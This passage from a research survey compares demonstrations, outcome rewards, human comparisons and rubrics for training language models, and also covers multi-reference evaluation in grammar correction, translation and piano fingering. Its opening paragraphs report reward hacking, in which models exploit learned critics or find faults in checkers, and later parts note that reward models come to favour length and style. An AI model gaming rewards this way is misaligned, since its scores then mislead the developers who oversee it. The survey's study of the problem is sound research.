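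Learned rewards are especially easy to exploit, because training can push a model toward outputs that the reward network wrongly scores highly. When Fanconi and colleagues had their critic score every token instead of only the end of a solution, the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4%, far below SFT. They think that scoring every token amplified the critic's errors. They had added mistakes to the demonstrations partly to guard against a related problem, in which a critic learns to reward the style of a good solution instead of its content.

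Low scores on Yu and colleagues' first measure can be a warning sign of reward hacking, presumably because a model that has found a trick needs little reasoning to reach its answer. Yu and colleagues note that another group has used a similar measure to detect reward hacking in mathematics and coding.

Copying has a similar problem. Deng and colleagues cite work on "teacher hacking", in which a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's particular flaws. But the faults of a model that copies are limited to what its teachers do, while a system that practises can find faults in the checker that nobody has thought of.

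When experts disagree about whether a result is good, the reward depends on which expert checks it. If a developer rewarded health answers according to one physician's verdicts, for example, random variation in those verdicts would mostly slow training, but the model would learn the physician's consistent preferences.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based reward teaches a language model to solve problems it could not solve before, or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. DeepSeek's description of new habits appearing spontaneously favours the first view. Deng and colleagues lean towards the second, describing the aim of such training as closing the gap between a model's success with one attempt and its success with many.

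The two views predict different things for pass@k, the score that counts the best of $k$ answers. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of attempts. With 16 attempts, it succeeds at least once

$$1 - 0.95^{16} = 56\%$$

of the time. If training on other problems raises the first figure to 50%, the model has become far more reliable at something it could already do. New ability would show up on problems that the original model failed even with thousands of attempts. The test works poorly when answers are easy to guess, since someone guessing among four options will be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

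GRPO can only strengthen attempts that the model has already made, which gives some support to the reliability view. Consistent with this, the model in Deng and colleagues' study rarely solved the hard questions and hardly improved on them. But a model can improve in stages, because success on easy problems makes certain steps more common, and those steps may help it solve harder problems. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play through many small improvements, though it used search to find better moves at every stage. Short training runs on small models with a thousand questions can't show how far this process goes in a large model trained for much longer.

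For many users, the distinction matters less than it seems, because someone who cannot check answers benefits greatly from a model that is nearly always right but gets no benefit from one that is right once in twenty attempts.

### What demonstrations still supply

A model can learn from outcome-based reward only if it sometimes succeeds, and demonstrations can help it get those first successes. In one method that Deng and colleagues tested, the model starts partway through an expert's solution. It first completes a nearly finished solution, then ones with more and more steps missing, until it solves the whole problem itself. It is rewarded only for a correct final answer and does not have to copy the expert's steps. This method scored 26.6% on their tests, compared with 24.5% for outcome reward alone.

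Copying can also be a poor start for training with outcome reward. In the same study, the model that copied R1's written solutions before this training scored 17.4%, well below the model that skipped the copying. Long, complicated solutions may suit only a model capable enough to follow them. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) used the same thousand questions with a larger model of 32 billion parameters. After copying, the larger model solved 64% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 11% on those problems before copying and 4% after.

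Even then, the model did not need all of the reasoning. When Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of each piece of reasoning and kept the beginning and end, the average score over three tests rose slightly, from 73.5% to 75.2%. Keeping only the end lowered it to 71.8%. The middle often contained repeated checks and abandoned ideas. A model wrote this reasoning too, so the result may not hold for solutions written by people, who usually leave such steps out.

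Demonstrations also teach a format. In Kim and colleagues' study, the chess analyses taught the model to state each claim in a predictable place, so a simple program could check it. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of SFT on good reasoning, done before the outcome-based training, made the model rely more on its reasoning and made that reasoning easier to follow. Extra rewards for those two qualities had a similar effect without demonstrations, but someone first had to define the qualities and find a way to measure them.

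The same is true of any behaviour the checker does not measure. A programming model rewarded for passing tests gets no extra reward for choosing clear names or leaving unrelated files alone. A developer can write a rule for each of these, as DeepSeek did for mixing languages, or show the model examples of good work. But competent programmers disagree about which names are clear and which explanations are good, so a developer who uses examples must again decide whose to copy.

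## Comparisons of human demonstrations and human judgements as training data

No program can check whether a summary is faithful, advice is sensible or a medical answer is good enough, so developers have to rely on people. People can write an example answer for the model to copy, compare two answers and pick the better one, or grade an answer against a list of criteria (a rubric). Comparisons and grades can serve as a reward, so the model can learn from its own attempts, as it does when a program checks the result.

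### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison shows which of two answers a judge prefers, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every answer $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Developers train a network, called a reward model, to give rewards that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. A formula converts the rewards into probabilities. For example, if one summary has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, judges should prefer the first 73% of the time. T-REX applies the same formula to ranked robot demonstrations.

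Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. If the reward model predicts that A wins with probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The best gap between the two rewards is therefore $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If 99 judges had preferred A, the gap would be 4.6.

The gap measures how reliably judges choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. If A only corrects a spelling mistake in B, nearly everyone will prefer it and the gap will be large. If A and B recommend different treatments and doctors are divided, the gap will be small, even though the choice matters far more to the patient. The gap is also the same, 0.85, whether every judge picks A 70% of the time or 70 of 100 judges always pick A and the other 30 always pick B.

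Training then raises the model's reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B. With $\beta = 1$, it gives A 70% of the time after training, which reproduces the judges' split as a clone reproduces its demonstrators' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. Like low-temperature sampling, a weak penalty therefore makes the model give the majority's choice almost every time.

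### Judges who want different things

Three editors are judging summaries. One wants a single sentence, one wants every detail, and one wants the writer's own words quoted. Each ranks their favourite kind first, a plain medium-length paraphrase second, and the other two kinds joint last.

The paraphrase beats each of the other kinds by two votes to one, and the other three kinds tie with one another. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly by giving the paraphrase a reward $\log 2 = 0.69$ above the rest. With a weak penalty, the trained model writes paraphrases for everyone, so no editor gets their first choice. This happens even if none of them would publish a paraphrase, because the rankings don't record whether a second choice is acceptable.

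A clone trained on the three editors' summaries would give each editor their favourite kind of summary a third of the time and a kind they dislike the rest of the time. A system can satisfy all three only if its input identifies the editor it is writing for. Training such a system requires recording who produced each demonstration or judgement.

Pooled judgements can also form a cycle. If one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of rewards can reproduce this pattern, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which predicts a tie in every comparison. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that a mixture of views often produces such cycles, and that the Bradley-Terry assumption is unreasonable for judgements pooled across people.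 They suggest research on models that predict the winner of each pair directly, without giving each answer a separate reward.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared copying with judgement on posts from the discussion site Reddit. The people who wrote the posts had added short summaries of their own, which served as the demonstrations. The procedure was:

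1. Fine-tune a language model on the posters' summaries.
2. Show hired judges pairs of summaries of the same post, drawn from several models and from the posters, and ask which is better. The published collection contains about 65,000 comparisons.
3. Train a reward model on the judges' choices.
4. Train the summarising model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. The penalty keeps the model from settling on one kind of summary and from writing text unlike anything the reward model has seen.

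Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human judgements to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time.

All the models wrote their summaries by greedy decoding, but the copying model still did not outperform its demonstrators. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the log-loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

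Longer summaries accounted for about a third of the improvement from training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on human judgements instead of human demonstrations. After an adjustment for length, judges still preferred the judgement-trained model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

The demonstrators in this study were ordinary Reddit users who had not written for these judges. The judges looked for a summary that would inform someone who had not read the post, while a poster may only have wanted to attract readers. The result therefore shows that a model trained on judgements can outperform casual demonstrators, but it is weaker evidence about experts who know what the judges want.

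Stiennon and colleagues trained the judges and monitored their agreement closely because the model in an earlier project had written summaries that the hired judges liked but the researchers considered fairly poor. The judges agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%, a kappa of about 0.46 if chance agreement is 50%.

### InstructGPT

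OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that about 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts. The prompts included requests to write stories, suggest ideas and answer questions.

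Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine supplies 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were.

About 73% of the time, judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a same-sized model trained only on the contractors' written answers. This is a closer test than the Reddit study because the contractors wrote their answers to train the model. But InstructGPT also learned from those answers before it learned from the rankings, so the comparison shows what judgements add to demonstrations, not which of the two a developer should collect with a fixed number of hours of human work.

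The contractors whose judgements trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3% and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on judgements from four-fifths of the contractors at a time. These models predicted the choices of those contractors with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6%. So the reward models mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared, although all the contractors came through the same few hiring channels.

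The study also repeats a pattern from the robot experiments. The copying model's loss on new demonstrations was lowest after one pass through the data, but further passes improved its score from the reward model and people's ratings of its answers. The researchers trained it for 16 passes and chose the final version by the reward model's score.

### Rubrics as rewards

A comparison gives no reason for the judge's choice. A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these into a reward with the formula

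$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known one, this becomes the ordinary checked reward for a correct result.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

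| Type of criterion | Weight of each | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Uses the right formula; recommends about 150 units |
| Important | 0.7 | Explains why the first dose is partial; shows the steps; uses the patient's data |
| Optional | 0.3 | Interprets the test result |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection |

The weights add to 5.3. An answer that used the right formula and the patient's data but recommended all 780 units would still earn at least $1.7/5.3 = 0.32$. GRPO compares each attempt only with others in its group, so training could reinforce this answer if the other attempts scored lower.

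Gunjal and colleagues got better overall results when the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This lets the judge mark a dangerous answer down heavily, but makes it harder to tell how the judge arrived at the mark.

One study compared several kinds of training for Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench health questions and scored the results on 1,000 other HealthBench questions. All the rubric rewards use the single mark.

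| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward: judge's mark with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Reward: judge's mark after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reward: rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reward: rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Reward: rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Copying expert answers came last, but the answers were useful for grading. Letting the judge read one raised the score by almost 8 points, and letting a model read one before writing the rubric raised it by almost 4. Rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as rubrics that physicians wrote. A developer who already has expert answers may therefore get more from using them to grade the model's attempts than from training the model to copy them.

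The size of the advantage over copying is less certain. The test scores answers with rubrics, which favours models that trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues describe their weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking against a reference answer, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 points. A separate experiment on multiple-choice science questions provides some evidence that does not depend on rubric grading. Accuracy was up to 7% higher in relative terms after rubric training than after training on unguided marks.

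More detailed weighting did not clearly help. In another set of runs, the score was 34.9% with only the essential criteria, 37.2% with full rubrics, and 38.8% with full rubrics without importance labels.

Later research has used rubrics both alongside checked results and in place of them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining the two outperformed either alone, and other work that uses rubrics to penalise unsound steps in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites rubric training for models that handle images. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and draws on feedback from subject experts.

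A rubric does not settle disagreements between experts. If physicians differ about the right first dose, someone still has to choose which dose to write into the rubric. Physicians can also disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion, as they did in more than a fifth of cases in the HealthBench data.

### Professional work by people and models

If models produce better work than the people they could copy, a developer has less reason to buy demonstrations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models against professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing slides, spreadsheets and legal documents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's version with a model's, without being told which was which.

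On 220 of these tasks, the experts rated the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Later models have done much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these results for wins and ties together:

| Model | As good as or better than the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
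| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These are a developer's figures for its own model on its own test, and they do not separate wins from ties. Newer models are mostly compared with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking on the same tasks that includes models from November 2026, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, but its scores come from comparisons between models and do not measure how far the leaders are ahead of professionals.

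The graders in the original study agreed with one another 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured the model's work. About 29% classed it as unfit for use, including roughly 3% that classed it as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. The rest, a little under half, called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate counts all these losses equally, though one catastrophic answer may do more harm than many slightly weaker ones.

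According to OpenAI, graders preferred the professional's version to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons. If a developer paid professionals to write answers for every task, graders would therefore rate most of those answers no higher than the model's own. It would be better to pay for judgements of the model's attempts first, then buy demonstrations for the tasks it does badly.

Judging also takes less time and money. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's version, at a cost of $86. One demonstration therefore costs about as much as four reviews, but it contains a whole solution, while a comparison records only which version is better. None of these studies had one group of experts write demonstrations and another spend the same amount of time judging, and then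 compared the models trained on their work.

Demonstrations probably remain more valuable for work that GDPval leaves out. It gives full instructions for each task and excludes work that depends on specialised company software, unwritten knowledge or discussion with colleagues. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions and left it to work out the context. The example for each task also comes from one professional, so a model that beats it may still have something to learn from the best people in the field.

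### The claim that judging is easier than producing

Many people can recognise a good summary that they could not have written. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between finding a solution and checking one. For example, someone checking a route through a maze only has to see that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone finding the route has to work out which way to turn at every junction.

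Swamy and colleagues use this idea to explain why a longer method of training on comparisons usually works better in practice than direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model to favour the preferred answer in each recorded pair. The longer method first trains a reward model on the same pairs, lets the language model write new answers, ranks them with the reward model and trains the language model on the rankings. Its advantage is puzzling because the new answers add no information about what people want, as every ranking comes from the original comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods give the same result when the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

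Their explanation requires that the rule for recognising a good answer be simpler than the rule for producing one, and that a network be able to learn simpler rules from fewer examples. The reward model then learns the simple rule from the available comparisons, and the language model learns what to write by training on that reward. DPO has to learn the complicated rule directly from the same limited data.

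They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model and training formula for both methods. The longer method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every dataset size they tried. A reward model much smaller than the language model chose between summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests the rule for judging summaries is fairly simple.

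The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that there was little left to plan. The longer method then improved results by only about one percentage point.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order. A judge would have to know the reference text to apply this score, and a writer who knew that text could simply copy it. The longer method gave no improvement.

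These results support the claim for networks that learn to judge, but they do not show that people judge more accurately than they write, because a language model, GPT-4o, decided most of the comparisons. The experiment also did not compare judgements with demonstrations, because both methods trained on judgements. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered.

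The times reported in GDPval show that human experts review work faster than they do it. Faster review does not make their judgements accurate, however. The experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so they were not applying an obvious rule.

### Errors that judges miss

Judging work can be harder than producing it when errors are not visible in the work itself. An honest historian knows which sources she has read, but someone comparing her essay with one that cites twenty invented references may have to look up every reference. If the judge checks only the style, a fluent essay with invented references can win, and the reward model will learn to score such essays higher.

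Judges do better when they have the evidence in front of them. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A contractor could notice a made-up fact by reading the prompt. But a judge who has never heard of a rare drug interaction would have no similar way to notice that a medical answer had left it out.

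Length and appearance can also sway a comparison. Length accounted for part of the preference for the trained model's Reddit summaries, and Gunjal and colleagues cite several studies in which reward models learned to favour length or formatting. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won more comparisons overall than GPT-5. Claude stood out for layout and appearance, and GPT-5 for accuracy. Instructions to check the formatting, avoid needless words and verify the work raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Layout is part of the quality of a slide presentation, so these preferences are not necessarily mistakes, but they become a problem when good layout leads a judge to miss a wrong calculation.

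A confident tone poses a similar risk. If one answer gives a dose without qualification and another explains why the dose is uncertain, a patient may prefer the first even when the second is right. The bias does not always favour confident answers, since Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

Adding judges, like adding demonstrators, does not correct an error that most of them share, but giving judges better guidance can help. Gunjal and colleagues tested judge models on pairs of health answers, one of which had been deliberately altered. Models of every size tested identified the better answer more often with a rubric than without one, and more often still when the rubric's author had seen a reference answer.

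## Evaluation studies of scoring against one reference or several

Many tests use a program instead of a judge to compare the system's output with a reference, an answer that a person has written, and count how much of it matches. This is cheap and repeatable, but a good output loses marks whenever the reference is a different good answer.

Multiple-reference evaluation scores each output against several independent human answers to the same item. Pass@k instead lets the system give several answers. Extra references account for differences between acceptable answers, but they don't correct errors that the reference writers share.

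### How many good answers the references cover

Suppose a question has ten good answers and people are equally likely to give any of them. A system gives one of the ten, and $M$ people independently write references. Each reference differs from the system's answer with probability 0.9, so at least one matches with probability

$$1 - 0.9^M.$$

| References | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
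| Chance that a good answer matches | 10% | 19% | 34% | 65% | 88% |

A flawless system therefore scores 10% against one reference and 65% against ten. Some people write the same answer, so ten references do not cover all ten good answers. The system would need 44 references to score 99%.

In real tasks people favour some answers over others. If they give answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, a system that answers as they do finds a match with probability

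$$\sum_y p(y)\left[1 - (1-p(y))^M\right].$$

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, define the coverage of a set of references as the chance that it includes a new human answer. With one reference, coverage is the chance that two people give the same answer, so the score of a flawless system that varies its answers as people do is determined by how often people agree.

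Low coverage does not change the ranking of systems if it affects them all equally. With ten equally likely correct answers and one reference, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 8% and one that is right 60% of the time scores 6%, so the better system still ranks higher.

Scoring against references can misrank systems that tend to give different good answers. Suppose a question has six good answers, and half of all people give the same one while the rest divide equally among the other five. Against one reference, a system that always gives the common answer scores 50%, while one that varies its answers as people do scores 30%. With four references, the scores rise to 94% and 64%. The more conventional system scores higher even though both always give good answers, and a system can outscore people in the same way.

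### Four ways to score a piano fingering

Nakamura and colleagues had to score fingering programs on music that pianists play in different ways. They used the thirty pieces with several fingerings and proposed four measures:

- **General match rate:** the share of notes on which the program uses the same finger as a given pianist, averaged over the pianists.
- **Highest match rate:** the same share for whichever one pianist comes closest to the program.
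- **Soft match rate:** the share of notes on which the program's finger matches at least one pianist's.
- **Recombination match rate:** the match with a fingering pieced together from several pianists. This fingering may switch between pianists only at a note they play with the same finger, and each switch costs as much as one wrong finger.

For the last measure, let $E$ be the number of mismatches plus the number of switches, for whichever combination makes that total smallest. Over $N$ notes the rate is

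$$M_{\text{rec}} = \frac{N - E}{N}.$$

Two invented cases show how the measures differ. In the first, a C and the E above it are played at the same time. One pianist plays them with fingers 1 and 3, and another with 3 and 5. A program assigns finger 3 to both notes. Each note's fingering matches one of the pianists, but one finger cannot press both keys without also hitting the D between them.

In the second case, two pianists use the same finger only on the fifth of ten notes. The program follows the first pianist up to that note and the second from there on.

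| | General | Highest | Soft | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger 3 on both notes of the chord | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Switch between pianists at a shared finger | 55% | 60% | 100% | 90% |

The general rate makes no allowance for variation between pianists, so even an exact copy of one loses marks wherever the others differ. Under the highest rate, a program may follow any pianist's style but must keep to it for the whole passage. The soft rate allows any mixture of styles, including one that nobody could play. The recombination rate allows a change of style where the hands could plausibly make it, but counts it as one mistake.

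Nakamura and colleagues tested several programs, including an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. The best was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which, here, the probability of each finger depends on the fingers used for the previous three notes. In a simpler version, it depends only on the finger used for the previous note.

| | General | Highest | Soft | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
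| Best model (looks back three notes) | 64.5% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 77.8% |
| Simpler model (looks back one note) | 61.7% | 68.3% | 82.8% | 74.0% |
| Neural network | 61.3% | 66.1% | 82.8% | 69.5% |
| People | 71.4% | 79.1% | 90.8% | 84.3% |

The neural network ties with the simpler model on the soft rate but is 4.5 points behind on recombination. It chooses individually reasonable fingers about as often, but is worse at putting them in a consistent order, which the soft rate does not measure.

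People lead on all four measures, although the last three are slightly harder for them. A pianist whose own fingering was among the references would automatically score 100% on those three, so Nakamura and colleagues compared each pianist only with the others. On a piece with four fingerings, the programs are compared with four references and each pianist with three. An extra reference can raise the last three rates but never lower them, so people's lead on those measures is probably a little larger than the table shows. The general rate is an average, so the number of references does not favour either side.

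The pianists' soft rate also roughly indicates how much the references leave out. On about 9% of notes, a pianist used a finger that none of the others did, and most of these choices were presumably sound. The best model chose a finger that no pianist used on 14.5% of notes, so many of its apparent errors may be sound too. Nakamura and colleagues say that their measures do not separate acceptable errors from unacceptable ones, and that pianists would have to judge the fingerings.

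### How BLEU uses several references

Translation tests also have to decide how far an output may mix references. BLEU, a score that researchers at IBM published in 2002, counts short runs of words. For each length $n$ from 1 to 4, it takes the share $p_n$ of the output's runs that also appear in a reference, and combines these shares as

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The factor $B$ is below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference closest to it in length, and 1 otherwise. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. For example, if the most times any reference contains "the" is two, the output "the the the the" has two matches, not four.

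If the output is "the doctor examined the child" and the only reference is "the physician examined the child", four of the output's five words match, as do two of its four pairs of adjacent words. With a second reference, "the doctor saw the child", all five words and three of the four pairs match. The pair "doctor examined" still doesn't match because neither reference contains it.

BLEU therefore pools fragments from different references, much as the soft match rate does, but its matching of longer runs of words penalises bad joins. If the references are "he gave up smoking" and "he quit smoking", every word of "he quit up smoking" matches, but the pair "quit up" does not. The penalty does not indicate quality, since "doctor examined" is a good join and is penalised just as much.

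BLEU does not measure how much of the references' wording the output includes, because a good translation does not have to contain both "doctor" and "physician". Its length factor partly makes up for this by penalising outputs that leave things out.

Adding references can also make scores harder to compare. SARI, a score for text simplification programs, combines references in a way that keeps an exact copy of one from getting full marks. Choshen and Abend found that such a copy's score fell as they added references.

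### Grammar correction with up to nine references

For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten native English speakers correct the same 50 student essays. The annotators produced ten different corrections of one sentence, which began "To put it in the nutshell" and said that people "should have the obligation" to tell relatives about a genetic test. Across all the essays, one annotator made 5,560 changes and another made 2,391.

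Bryant and Ng scored corrections by a measure called $F_{0.5}$,

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the system's changes that match the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's changes that the system makes. The formula gives more weight to $P$, since a false correction annoys a user more than a missed one. With several references, the scoring program uses whichever one gives the best score for each sentence and does not mix them within a sentence.

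The choice of a single reference made a large difference to the score. The best system from a 2014 competition scored from 23.7 to 30.7, depending on which annotator supplied the reference. The references from the competition's two official annotators gave scores at opposite ends of that range.

Bryant and Ng then scored the system, and each annotator, against every possible group of the other annotators:

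| References | Average annotator | Best system | System's score as a share of the annotator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% |
| 4 | 65.1 | 45.9 | 71% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% |

Adding a second reference raised the average annotator's score by nearly 11 points, while adding a ninth raised it by only one. Even with nine references, competent annotators lost more than a quarter of the marks. They scored close to 90 on noun number and verb agreement, where a correction usually adds or removes an "s", but much lower on word choice.

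Bryant and Ng compared three systems and found the same ranking however many references they used. In this case, the extra references only corrected the impression that the systems were very poor.

Bryant and Ng suggested dividing a system's score by the average annotator's, as in the last column. Choshen and Abend object that this assumes low coverage hurts every system equally. They collected crowd workers' corrections of 52 short sentences and estimated statistically that the average sentence has about 1,350 different corrections. Fewer than nine of these would each be given by at least 1% of people, and together they account for only 58% of what people would write.

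Other workers judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time, so most of the rare corrections were not mistakes. On these estimates, a flawless system that varies its corrections as people do would exactly match at least one of 20 references only about half the time.

The same flawless system would score an $F_{0.5}$ of 42 against two references, and two systems from 2016 scored higher. Choshen and Abend take this as evidence that a system can outscore humans by making a few safe changes. However, their figure for humans comes from crowd workers' corrections of short sentences. Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 56.7 against two references, so the systems may not have outscored careful annotators.

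### Why few references favour leaving errors alone

Choshen and Abend also explain why systems would make too few changes. Suppose a system finds a suspicious phrase, and let

- $d$ be the probability that the phrase really is wrong,
- $c$ be the probability that the system's correction is valid,
- $v$ be the probability that a valid correction appears among the references.

Leaving the phrase alone earns the mark with probability $1-d$, and correcting it earns the mark with probability $cv$. The system does better to leave the phrase alone if

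$$cv < 1 - d.$$

With $d = 0.7$, $c = 0.6$ and $v = 0.4$, a correction earns the mark 24% of the time and doing nothing earns it 30% of the time. A writer would prefer the correction, which is valid 60% of the time, to a phrase that has a 30% chance of being right. In this example, correcting the phrase scores higher on average only if coverage is above 50%. A score such as $F_{0.5}$, which penalises wrong changes more heavily, increases the advantage of doing nothing.

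Systems of the time did behave this way. A human annotator changed six words in 36 of the essays' sentences, but no system changed six words in more than five sentences. The systems also attempted a larger share of the errors with few possible corrections, such as noun number, than of those with many, such as word choice. Low coverage would produce this pattern, but so would word choice being harder to correct. Choshen and Abend do not claim to have separated the two causes.

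### The standing of human translations

References are also less useful if they are wrong or if systems do better than the people who wrote them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the annual tests run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In some of these tests, raters mark errors in the human reference as well as in the systems' translations.

In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with these ratings. In 2024, it did not rank first in any of the three pairs. It ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while the two references for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

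The share of segments with an error is a poor guide to how a reference compares with the systems. The 2022 English to Chinese reference had errors marked in 86% of its segments but still ranked first, because the systems did worse.

Kim and colleagues then damaged good references on purpose and checked whether automatic scores reacted. They kept each translation fixed and changed its reference in one of seven ways, such as adding typing errors, reversing the meaning or replacing names. For six of the seven, the damaged reference raised the score in at most 14% of segments, whichever measure they used. Replaced names gave very different results:

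| Score | How it compares texts | Segments where the wrong names raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | Shared runs of characters | 98% |
| BERTScore | Numerical representations of words | 95% |
| UniTE | Network trained on human ratings | 65% |
| xCOMET-XXL | Network trained on human ratings | 27% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | Network trained on human ratings | 23% |

The last two scores rated the clean reference at least as high as the altered one in about three-quarters of segments, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no score detects wrong names is too strong for these two. They did worse when fewer names were changed, with figures of 38% and 30% at the lowest level. Having few wrong names is more realistic, since 87% of the real references with a name error contain only one.

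The chrF result is hard to explain. If a translation has the right name, changing the name in the reference should reduce the number of characters they share, but the average score rose by 43 points out of 100. GPT-5.5 produced the altered references and may have changed more than the names. Until someone explains the rise, the figures in the table are weak evidence about the effect of changing names alone.

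The effect on rankings was also smaller than one might expect from the table. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems using references with wrong names, xCOMET and MetricX reversed the order of one to three of the 36 pairs of systems, and chrF reversed six to eight. In the three sets of real references where name errors were recorded separately, they made up only 3 to 15% of the marked errors.

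A test on naturally flawed references was inconclusive. Kim and colleagues took 288 German translations in which raters had found no error and scored them against a second human reference. The chrF and xCOMET scores were lower where that reference had errors. But a measure that uses no reference also gave lower scores there, so those sentences may simply have been harder to translate.

### Accuracy and fluency

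Other raters give human translators more credit. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators judged one human translation and seven systems from the 2024 campaign, all from English into Russian. They gave separate marks for accuracy, meaning faithfulness to the source, and for fluency:

| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
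| Human translation | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| Best system (Dubformer) | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |

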